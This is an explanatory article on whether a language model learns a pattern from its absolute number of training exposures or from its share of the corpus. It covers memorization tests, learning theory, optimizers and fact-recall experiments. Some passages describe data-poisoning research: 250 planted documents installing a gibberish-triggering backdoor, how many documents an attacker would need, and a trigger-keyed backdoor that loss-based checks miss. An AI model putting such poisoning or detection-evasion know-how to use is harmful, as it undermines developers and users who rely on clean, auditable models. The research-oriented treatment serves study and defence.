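# Absolute Exposure Counts and Relative Data Share: What Determines What a Model Learns

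## What separates a pattern's number of occurrences from its share of the data?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, piece by piece, from a training corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. What it learns about any one thing depends partly on how often that thing appears, which can mean either the number of occurrences or their share of the corpus. If a phone number is printed on 100 web pages, it occurs 100 times regardless of what else the corpus contains, but those pages become a smaller share of the corpus when the developer adds pages about something else.

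A pattern here is anything a model could learn from examples, such as a passage, a fact, or a habit of answering a certain phrase in a certain way. Under the count hypothesis, a model learns a pattern once it has appeared often enough in training, and the amount of other text hardly matters. Under the share hypothesis, the pattern must make up a large enough share of the training data, so 100 occurrences might suffice in a small corpus but not in a large one.

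The answer matters for privacy. Erasure requests under European data protection law assume that someone can verify the removal, and copyright cases depend partly on whether word-for-word output is evidence of copying, as Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) note in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. A developer who cannot find every copy of a leaked address could try diluting the copies with other data. This leaves the number of copies unchanged, so only the share hypothesis gives a reason to expect it to work.

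The distinction also matters for security. Developers gather much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant poisoned documents written to teach a model some unwanted behaviour. Often this is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the corpus if success depends on their share of the data, but stays the same if it depends on their count.

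A few names dominate any large body of text, and the great majority are rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. Collecting ten times as much text of the same kind would multiply every count by about ten and leave every share roughly unchanged. If the share hypothesis is right, the extra text alone would do little to help a model learn facts about rare names.

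### How training works

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), "highest" becomes "high" and "est". The model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training adjusts.

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the expected loss, which is the average over the whole training distribution.

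The computer processes the corpus in batches of text. For each batch, it calculates a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would affect the batch's average loss. It then moves all the parameters a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss. This is one gradient step, and a long training run contains many of them. One full pass through the corpus is an epoch.

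Training compute rises with both model size and the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one against the other. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss for that budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) drew on more than 400 trained models to arrive at the usual rule that the number of training tokens should double when model size doubles. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the 2022 paper was unclear about how to count parameters, with interpretations differing by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 under all three interpretations tested.

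Many developers deliberately train small models on more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025, recent models with downloadable parameters had used about 20 times the recommended amount of data per parameter.

### Count, share and corpus size

An exposure is one occurrence of a pattern in the data a model trains on. Write *n* for the count, the total number of exposures over the training run, *D* for the size of the corpus, and *p* for the share, the fraction of the training data that the pattern makes up. Then

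*n* = *pD*.

The pattern and the data have to be measured in the same unit. If *D* is a number of documents, *n* is the number of documents that contain the pattern. If *D* is a number of tokens and each exposure fills *ℓ* tokens, the share is *p* = *nℓ*/*D*. Van Duijn and colleagues define *D* as the tokens the model processes during training, including repeats, so a second epoch doubles both *n* and *D* and leaves *p* unchanged.

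To separate the effect of a pattern's count from the effect of its share, an experimenter has to change the corpus size, *D*. Suppose one model is trained on a corpus with 10 copies of a sentence, and another on a corpus of the same size with 100 copies. The count and the share both rise tenfold, so any result that fits one hypothesis also fits the other.

| Design | What changes | Count hypothesis predicts | Share hypothesis predicts |
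|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus size | *n* and *p* rise together | Stronger learning | Stronger learning |
| Fixed count | *D* rises, *p* falls | No change | Weaker learning |
| Fixed share | *D* and *n* rise together | Stronger learning | No change |

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used the fixed-count design, inserting the same 79.9 million tokens of book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. They also randomly assigned each text a number of copies, from 0 to 256, which allows a rough fixed-share comparison. For texts of equal length, 16 copies in the smaller corpus make up nearly the same share as 64 in the larger.

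The truth could also lie between the two hypotheses. Suppose the number of exposures a model needs to learn a pattern is proportional to *D*<sup>*a*</sup>. Under the pure count hypothesis, *a* is 0. Under the pure share hypothesis, *a* is 1, because a fixed threshold for *p* means the required *n* grows in proportion to *D*. If *a* were 0.5, a corpus 100 times larger would require 10 times as many exposures. So if an experiment shows that dilution weakens learning somewhat, this rules out the pure count hypothesis but does not establish the pure share hypothesis.

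### 250 documents in two corpora

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 poisoned documents in the training data of models of several sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The smallest model had 600 million parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 12 billion tokens, of which the poisoned documents made up 0.0035%. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens, so the same number of poisoned documents made up 0.00016%, a share almost 22 times smaller.

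If the poisoned documents are spread evenly, one appears every 48 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about every billion in the larger. With a batch size of one million tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, a poisoned document fills about 0.17% of its batch in either corpus. The next one comes 48 batches later in the smaller corpus and more than 1,000 batches later in the larger. Dilution at a constant batch size therefore doesn't change an exposure's weight within its own gradient step, but it does lengthen the training between exposures, during which the model may lose what it learned from the last one.

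Souly and colleagues point out that earlier researchers assumed an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At their average document length, an attacker would need about 7,100 documents to reach that share of the smaller corpus and 155,000 to reach it in the larger.

### Why model size gets in the way

Comparing those two models does not isolate the effect of corpus size, because the larger model was also trained on the larger corpus, and larger models learn more from each token. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the standard result from 2020 that a larger model reaches a given loss after fewer training tokens than a smaller one.

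If the 13-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from 250 documents exactly as well as the 600-million-parameter model did, the extra text may have made no difference. It may also have weakened the documents' effect, and the larger model's greater efficiency happened to offset the loss. Comparing compute-optimal models is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because compute-optimal training ties *D* to the number of parameters.

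The remedy is to vary the size of the corpus while keeping the model the same size. Souly and colleagues did this by also training their models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of data. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both of their corpora, which changes *D* fivefold at each model size.

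Developers choose from a far wider range of corpus sizes. The compute-optimal corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters is about 160 billion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. The same 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.00026% of the first corpus and 0.0000028% of the second, so their share would differ by a factor of more than 90 at the same model size. Applying results from a twofold or fivefold change to a difference this large requires a long extrapolation.

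### Deciding when a model has learned something

Each of these designs needs a test of whether the model has learned the pattern. Acquisition is the point at which the model passes that test. Experiments on count and share mostly use four kinds of test, and how many exposures a pattern needs can depend on which one the experimenter uses.

The simplest measure of memorization is the model's loss on the text. A low loss means the model predicts the passage well, and researchers often compare it with the loss of a model that never trained on the passage. In a stricter test, the experimenter supplies the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A model that does so has memorized the text verbatim.

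Fact recall tests whether a model can supply the content of a text without being prompted with the original wording. The biographies in *Hubble*, for instance, contain attributes such as a birthday and a nationality, which an experimenter can ask about directly. Experimenters test for a backdoor by giving the model the same kind of prompt with and without the trigger and comparing its responses. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, the trigger was supposed to make the model produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for unpredictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

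One reason the tests disagree is that loss falls gradually, while a passage counts as reproduced only if every token is correct. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Its loss is low, about 0.1 per token, but if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At a probability of 0.99, it will succeed about 60% of the time. If the model instead always chooses its most probable token, it will reproduce the passage every time in both cases. The same small improvement in loss can therefore look like sudden learning or like no change, depending on how the experimenter generates the text.

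The baseline matters too, since a model can predict some text well without having trained on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 2 to complete Wikipedia passages. When the endings were ten tokens long, it reproduced them for passages outside its training data about 24% as often as for passages inside. Short matches can therefore exaggerate memorization. Looking only at output can also understate it, because some of the book passages they studied in a larger model were far more probable than the baseline could explain, but still too improbable to expect in its output.

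Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that the choice of baseline can change which strings appear to be memorized first. They trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. By a fixed cutoff, a loss below 0.2, the model memorized the most frequent string first, in epoch 6, and the others in epochs 10 and 12. The order reversed when they instead counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below the best that a model trained without that string could reach. The frequent string shared more of its structure with the rest of the data, so a model could predict it fairly well without training on it, and its loss had to fall further to count as memorization. This is a problem for research on counts, because the same training run can support opposite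 conclusions about whether frequent patterns are memorized first.

Tests can also measure different parts of a model's behaviour. A model might easily recite a biography from its opening words but struggle to use it to answer a question, because the question cues the fact differently. Backdoors are an extreme case. Che and colleagues built models that reproduced a hidden text word for word when a prompt contained a reserved trigger, but the usual loss-based checks detected nothing wrong. Those checks measure how well a model predicts a text from the text's earlier words, which did not include the trigger.

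## Why would a pattern's share of the loss decide when it is learned?

Whichever test an experimenter uses to decide that a model has learned something, training itself only lowers the expected loss. The case for share starts from how that average breaks down into patterns. Suppose every training example depends on exactly one pattern. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of examples that depend on pattern *k*, and *L*<sub>k</sub> the model's average loss on those examples. The expected loss is then

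*L* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> *L*<sub>k</sub>,

where Σ means a sum over all the patterns. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇*L* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ∇*L*<sub>k</sub>,

where ∇ denotes a gradient. Each pattern therefore contributes its own gradient multiplied by its share. If one pattern makes up 1% of the data and an equally hard one makes up 0.01%, the common pattern pulls on the parameters 100 times as strongly in an average step. Diluting a pattern to a tenth of its share cuts its average pull to a tenth. At a constant batch size, this comes entirely from the longer gaps between exposures, since each exposure keeps its full weight in its own step.

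### Learning in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on this weighting to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with scale even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and according to the theory, a well-trained network learns the most frequently used ones first.

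*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* also assumes that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law, with the share of the *k*th most common quantum proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> for some positive number α. Once a model has learned the *m* most common quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from the rarer ones. Their shares add up to a total proportional to *m*<sup>−α</sup>, which falls smoothly as *m* grows. The smooth curve is an average over many sudden improvements, each too small to notice.

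Michaud and colleagues offer two rules for how data limits the number of quanta a model learns. For a single pass through the data, they suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*, which is a rule about share. For many passes over a fixed dataset, they suppose that the dataset must contain some threshold number of examples that use the quantum, which is a rule about count. Both rules predict that the removable loss falls in proportion to *D*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>, so we can't tell from a curve of average loss against data which rule is right.

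The multi-pass rule requires distinct examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory in the same way, assuming that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills. This assumption is reasonable for a skill such as arithmetic, which a model has to generalize from varied examples. It is less reasonable for a fact such as a phone number, because another copy of the same page gives the model another exposure to it.

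To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. Each required determining whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The bits differed between subtasks, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

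The evidence from real language is weaker. The researchers grouped 10,000 of a small language model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to one quantum. Group sizes fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, since the loss on most tokens improves gradually.

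A later study, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tracked the order in which real language models acquire skills. It recorded when models from four families first passed a fixed accuracy threshold on each of 91 simple tasks during training. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation was 0.87 between two models from the same project, one trained mainly on natural language and the other on a code-oriented mixture.

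If frequency alone set the order, such different mixtures should have produced less agreement, unless the relative frequencies of these skills happen to be similar in both. The order also depends on which skills build on others. Some of the tasks were combinations, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components. A model may therefore be unable to learn a skill before its prerequisites, however large the skill's own share of the loss. Michaud and colleagues had treated quanta as independent, though they acknowledged that a hierarchy might be more realistic.

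### The simplest model of repeated exposure

A small calculation shows how the share rule and the count rule can both be true. It assumes a model that stores each pattern separately and trains on one example per step. A pattern's strength runs from 0 (not learned) to 1 (fully learned). Each exposure to the pattern closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to 1, and every other step leaves its strength unchanged. This is the model in *Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) with the forgetting rate set to zero. The paper calls η the learning rate, which is also the usual term for the number that scales every training step.

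A given step contains the pattern with probability *p*, so the expected gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − η*p* per step. After *t* steps the gap is (1 − η*p*)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is very close to exp(−η*pt*) when η*p* is small. The expected strength is therefore

strength = 1 − exp(−η*pt*).

Suppose the model passes a test of learning when the strength reaches ε. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1/(1 − ε)) / (η*p*).

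The required number of steps is inversely proportional to share, as in the single-pass rule. But the expected number of exposures in *t* steps is *pt*, and multiplying both sides by *p* gives

*pt* = ln(1/(1 − ε)) / η.

The right-hand side no longer contains the share, so every pattern needs the same number of exposures. With ε = 0.9 and η = 0.1, that number is 2.3/0.1, or about 23.

| Share of the data | Step at which strength reaches 0.9 | Exposures by then |
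|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 2.3 million | about 23 |

In this model, share sets the order in which patterns are learned within a run, while count sets the threshold. Both hypotheses therefore predict that a model learns common facts before rare ones.

Suppose a pattern occurs 100 times in a corpus of 1 million examples, and the model learns it at about step 230,000. If a developer dilutes the corpus with 9 million unrelated examples and trains on everything once, the model learns the pattern at about step 2.3 million. In both runs this happens 23% of the way through, and by the end the pattern has had its 100 exposures and is almost fully learned. Dilution leaves the pattern less well learned only if the developer also stops training early, which reduces the number of exposures as well as the share. After 1 million steps on the larger corpus,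 the pattern has appeared about ten times and its strength is only 0.63.

This result also holds when the loss falls more slowly than an exponential. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple classification problem with the same kind of loss as language models. They proved that under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(*pt*), so it still depends on share and time only through their product, the number of exposures.

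### What the calculation leaves out

The share cancels only under some strong assumptions. One is that the model forgets nothing between exposures, whether they come ten steps apart or ten million. If it does forget, it forgets more over longer gaps, and share matters again. The calculation also assumes that the model has room for every pattern, so that common ones never crowd out rare ones.

It also assumes that patterns don't interfere with one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, simulated a model with fewer parameters than skills to learn. Some skills never developed, and performance on others fell below random guessing, because training on frequent skills moved shared parameters in the wrong direction. More exposures to a rare skill may not help much if training on common examples keeps undoing their effect.

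Shared parameters can also help a model learn rare patterns. In a version of their model with shared parameters, Gao and colleagues replace a pattern's share with a measure of how strongly the whole dataset supports a direction of change in the parameters. A rare pattern that resembles common ones can then be learned sooner than its own count would suggest. Kunstner and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, where examples have almost nothing in common. Each example is then effectively a separate pattern, so gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast. A class benefits from having 1,000 examples only if learning one of them helps with the others.

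Finally, the calculation gives every exposure the same value. In real training, that value depends on the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).

### Batch size and learning rate

In a batch of *B* examples, each example has a weight of 1/*B* in the average gradient, and one pass through the corpus takes only *D*/*B* steps. If the learning rate stays the same, each exposure contributes about 1/*B* as much as it would with a batch size of one, so the required count rises in proportion to *B*. In the example above, a batch size of 32 would raise it from 23 to about 740. Increasing the learning rate by the same factor can cancel this effect only up to a point. In a simplified model of gradient descent, Kunstner and colleagues show that training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high for the most frequent class,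 so a developer can't keep raising it to help the rare ones.

Experiments on batch size complicate this explanation. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the training of a small language model on ordinary text mixed with made-up facts. The batch size rose from 32 to 1,024 sequences while the number of made-up sequences per batch stayed the same, so their share fell to about 0.06–0.13% and they had less influence on each step. The model still memorized the stated facts better than it extended them to related items.

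*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that, contrary to the simple calculation, raising the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens increased verbatim memorization in 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same total number of tokens. The increase was largest for sequences seen more than 32 times. This may be because a batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many updates between exposures, so the model has less opportunity to forget.

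Developers also vary the learning rate during a run. Lu and Zhang (2026) used a typical schedule in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They raised the rate over the first 2% of steps, held it steady, and then reduced it linearly to zero over the last 20%. In the simple model, an exposure halfway through that final decline has half the effect of one at the peak rate. The average rate over the whole run is 89% of the peak, so a pattern with evenly spread exposures would need about 26 instead of 23.

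Liu, Liu and colleagues found in simulations that skills the model has already learned keep bouncing around their best values, which uses up part of each update. Lowering the learning rate can therefore also help, because it reduces the bouncing and leaves more of each update for skills that are still developing.

### How Adam changes the weight of a rare pattern

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, also divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If a parameter is used for only one pattern, and every batch contains examples of that pattern, the pattern's share of the loss scales both the gradient and the estimate, so it cancels out. The parameter then moves as fast for a rare pattern as for a common one.

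Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens into groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on every group. They reproduced the effect with images by adding about 10,000 classes of five images each to a dataset with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half the data. Each step in that experiment used the full dataset, so the cause can't be that small random batches tend to miss rare examples.

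This undermines the rule that learning time is proportional to 1/*p*. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that the rule makes sense only for SGD. When they trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn. It therefore needed about a fifth as many exposures as the common task, so the number of exposures required was not constant either.

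They explored the reason with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. While a common skill is developing, its larger gradient determines which way nearly every parameter moves. Once the model has learned that skill, its gradient shrinks and the rare skill's gradient takes over, so the rare skill starts later but then develops at full speed. In their simulations with two skills, the time to learn the rare one grew roughly as 1/*p* under SGD and levelled off at twice the common skill's time under sign descent, with Adam in between. Frequency still determined the order of learning, but the delays were much shorter than those assumed in the quantization model.

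The same pattern appears when models learn facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With every optimizer, the model learned the details of people who appeared often almost perfectly. For people who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and a newer optimizer called Muon did best. Muon works on whole matrices of parameters and gives equal strength to each independent direction in an update. The paper's theory suggests that how well Adam learns rare facts depends on how much the model's internal representations of different facts overlap.

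Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, reached a compatible result by calculating how long training can keep favouring the majority of the data, whatever the minority contains. The size of the minority affects that time less under idealized versions of Adam and Muon than under gradient descent. The model hasn't necessarily learned the minority when that time ends, but in their experiments on language, tables and images, Adam and Muon also did better than SGD on minority data.

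Adam's advantage depends on the data. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank. On such data, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach an accurate solution grows almost linearly with vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size. Gradient descent scales better when a few common words dominate more heavily. Batch size also matters, since *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found plain SGD competitive when batches are very small.

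*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) explains why Adam, unlike SGD, can make a model underestimate the probability of very rare tokens. When such a token appears, it produces a large gradient that raises its predicted probability, but the same gradient inflates the estimate of gradient size that Adam divides by. During the long gap before the token appears again, many small gradients lower the probability, and each lowers it by more as the estimate shrinks. Kar solved this exactly for a version of Adam without momentum, assuming evenly spaced occurrences. If the gap between occurrences equals the time over which Adam averages, the predicted probability settles at 77% of the token's true frequency. If the gap is ten times longer, it settles at 3%. With a common setting that averages over about 20 steps and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the bias becomes substantial for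 tokens rarer than about 1 in 82,000.

But most parameters in a language model serve many patterns, so a single rare fact barely affects Adam's estimate of their gradients. Lu and Zhang built a model of this case. In it, the rest of the data determines the number Adam divides by, each exposure to the fact adds a fixed amount of progress, and the language model can recall the fact once its total progress passes a threshold. As in the calculation without Adam, the fact needs a certain number of exposures, but that number depends on how noisy the background gradients are. If extra noise doubles their average squared size, each exposure adds 1/√2 as much progress, and the fact needs about 1.4 times as many exposures.

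They tested this by training models with 4-bit arithmetic, which adds rounding errors to the gradients. These models needed 1.32 times as many exposures as models trained with standard 16-bit arithmetic to recall facts from invented biographies, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. The loss on held-out data rose by only about 0.5% and 2%, respectively. Lu and Zhang's account implies that diluting a fact with more text of the same kind should leave the required count roughly unchanged, whereas adding text that makes the gradients noisier should raise it. Like the simpler calculation, their account assumes the model forgets nothing between exposures.

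## How many exposures does a text or a fact take, and do larger models need fewer?

The 23 exposures in the simple calculation depended on two numbers picked for illustration. Real figures have to come from experiments, and the first experiments were on text that a model could reproduce word for word.

In 2021, researchers found a document in GPT-2's training data that repeated certain links to Reddit posts, some of them hundreds of times. They gave three versions of the model the start of such a link and generated 10,000 continuations from each version. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link in their sample that occurred at least 33 times, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, produced none. When the researchers also supplied the six random characters that identify the post, this model produced only the link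 that occurred 359 times.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested about 500,000 passages instead of this handful of links. The passages came from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text used to train the GPT-Neo family of models. For each passage, the researchers gave a model everything except the last 50 tokens and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly when it always chose the most probable token.

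The fraction of passages that the models reproduced rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to about 900. Going from 5 copies to 50 therefore added about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, which is one argument for removing duplicates before training.

The steady rise in the fraction over more than two orders of magnitude suggests that passages differ greatly in how many exposures they need. If they all needed the same number, as in the simple calculation, the fraction would jump from near 0 to near 1 at that number. Carlini and colleagues found that their largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced some infrequent passages, mostly ones that were easy to complete. It failed on others that occurred thousands of times, though often only by a few unimportant characters.

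Passages with more copies are usually memorized more often, but their content can reverse this trend. T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words instead of continuing a text, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196. Most passages in the first group were mainly blank space.

In the GPT-Neo family, which ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 tokens in the largest model. The same passages would therefore have seemed to need more exposures in a test with short prompts.

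Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, counted each full pass through a dataset as one exposure. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text until the models correctly predicted 90% of the tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. The difference almost disappeared at a target of 40%, because models of every size reached it within the first few passes.

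This is a much weaker test than reproducing whole passages exactly. The result also depends on the training task. When the models were trained to fill in hidden words, the smaller ones were ahead until the target rose above 60% to 70%, where the larger ones overtook them.

### Verbatim recall after 16 to 64 exposures

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* mixed book excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long, into educational web text, in groups of 500 that each appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128. It then gave each model the opening of an excerpt and compared the model's next 500 tokens with the original. The score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Two unrelated texts score about 0.18.

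Substantial recall began at about 64 exposures for a model with 1 billion parameters, 32 for one with 3 billion and 16 for one with 8 billion. The scores for the smallest and largest models, after a 500-token prompt, show how recall and prediction developed:

| Exposures | Overlap, 1 billion | Overlap, 8 billion | Perplexity, 1 billion | Perplexity, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
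| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

After eight exposures, the larger model predicted the excerpts far better than excerpts it had seen once, but its continuations overlapped with the originals barely more than unrelated text would. Most of the improvement in loss came before the model could reproduce much of the text.

The thresholds are approximate because the researchers read them off a chart and because the tested counts doubled at each step above eight copies. A threshold reported as 32 could lie between about 16 and 32. Some excerpts also took far fewer exposures than others. After eight exposures, the largest model could continue 2 of 500 excerpts for 50 tokens without a mistake. After 128 exposures, it could continue 248 of them for 8,000 tokens from a 50-token prompt.

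All three models trained on the same 83 billion tokens, so a given excerpt had the same count and the same share of the corpus in every model. This makes the comparison between model sizes fairer, but it also means that the thresholds can't show whether count or share matters. Sixty-four copies of an excerpt make up about 0.0006% of the corpus and 16 copies about 0.00016%, so the fall in the required number of copies is also a fall in the required share.

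The models differed in more than size. The largest had a lower learning rate, ten times the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and a shorter warm-up, while the two smaller ones used the same settings. Because the corpus was fixed, tokens per parameter also fell from about 83 to about 10 as the models grew. The comparison between the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters therefore isolates the effect of size better than comparisons that include the largest model.

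The paper suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters might memorize a sequence after two or three exposures. A power law through its smallest and largest models gives a little under four. Both estimates are extrapolations from three rough thresholds, and they assume that the trend continues to a model almost nine times larger than the largest one trained, which had 8 billion parameters.

The thresholds also apply only to excerpts that start at the beginning of a training sequence. The researchers trained further models on sequences whose first 4,000 tokens were unrelated book text, so that the repeated part began in the middle. Even after 256 exposures, the continuations of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.18, no better than unrelated text, but its perplexity on the repeated part had fallen from 82 after one exposure to 3.5. The model had learned a lot about these excerpts but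 could not recite them. A change in position and preceding text can therefore raise the required count from 16 to more than 256.

### Exposures to a fact

An exposure to a fact can be any text that conveys it, so the wording may differ each time.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birth date and employer, in random order. Each attribute had 50 possible sentence templates, so a model was unlikely to see the same wording of a whole biography twice. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits of information per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models that saw each fact 100 times.

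These figures describe a model's total capacity, so they don't mean that a single fact takes 1,000 exposures when the model has plenty of room. How much a model stores depends more on its design when facts get fewer exposures. All the designs that Allen-Zhu and Li tried stored about the same amount at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, those based on LLaMA and Mistral stored 1.3 times less than one based on GPT-2, even with the best learning rates the researchers found.

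Invented biographies state every fact outright, but ordinary text often doesn't. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia, split into 10.5 million chunks, and labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each chunk, including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "he". They treated a fact as a pair, such as a person and a country, and counted every chunk that mentioned both as an exposure. This count tracked a model's accuracy on questions about the fact better than the number of chunks that mentioned either one alone.

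One experiment tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps and compared its answers from one test to the next. Of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between two tests, the model forgot 5.2%, meaning that it answered them correctly in the first test but not in the second. Of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times, it learned 8%.

Both results look odd if learning depends only on the number of exposures, but each has a partial explanation. A model can forget only facts it has learned, and it has learned more of the frequent ones. Some correct answers about rare facts may be guesses, since a person's name can suggest a country or a religion. The model's answer about a fact it has barely learned may also switch between right and wrong with little change inside the model.

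The exposures also differed in how explicitly they named the two members of the pair. Among facts with more than 1,000 exposures, those the model answered correctly had a larger proportion that named both explicitly. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing it by rewriting indirect mentions as explicit ones. If explicit mentions do help the model learn, the number of useful exposures could be much lower than the number of chunks that mention both members.

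Model size helped less here than with verbatim text. The models ranged from 170 million to 1 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on facts that occurred in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference for facts in 1 to 100 chunks. If larger models needed fewer exposures for everything, they should have done somewhat better on these rarer facts too.

### Extra exposures that barely affect the loss

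The most detailed measurements of exposures per fact come from Lu and Zhang, whose 4-bit arithmetic results appear in the previous section. Developers use numbers with fewer bits to make training cheaper, and usually judge the result by the loss on held-out text. In their November 2026 study, Lu and Zhang examine whether two models with almost the same loss have also learned rare facts equally well.

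Its biographies contain six facts about each invented person. The researchers divided the people evenly into nine groups, with each person in a group appearing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, and shuffled all the biographies into one stream. Each appearance was a newly written biography that stated each fact using one of five templates. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "was born in", and checked whether its top prediction was the first token of the right answer.

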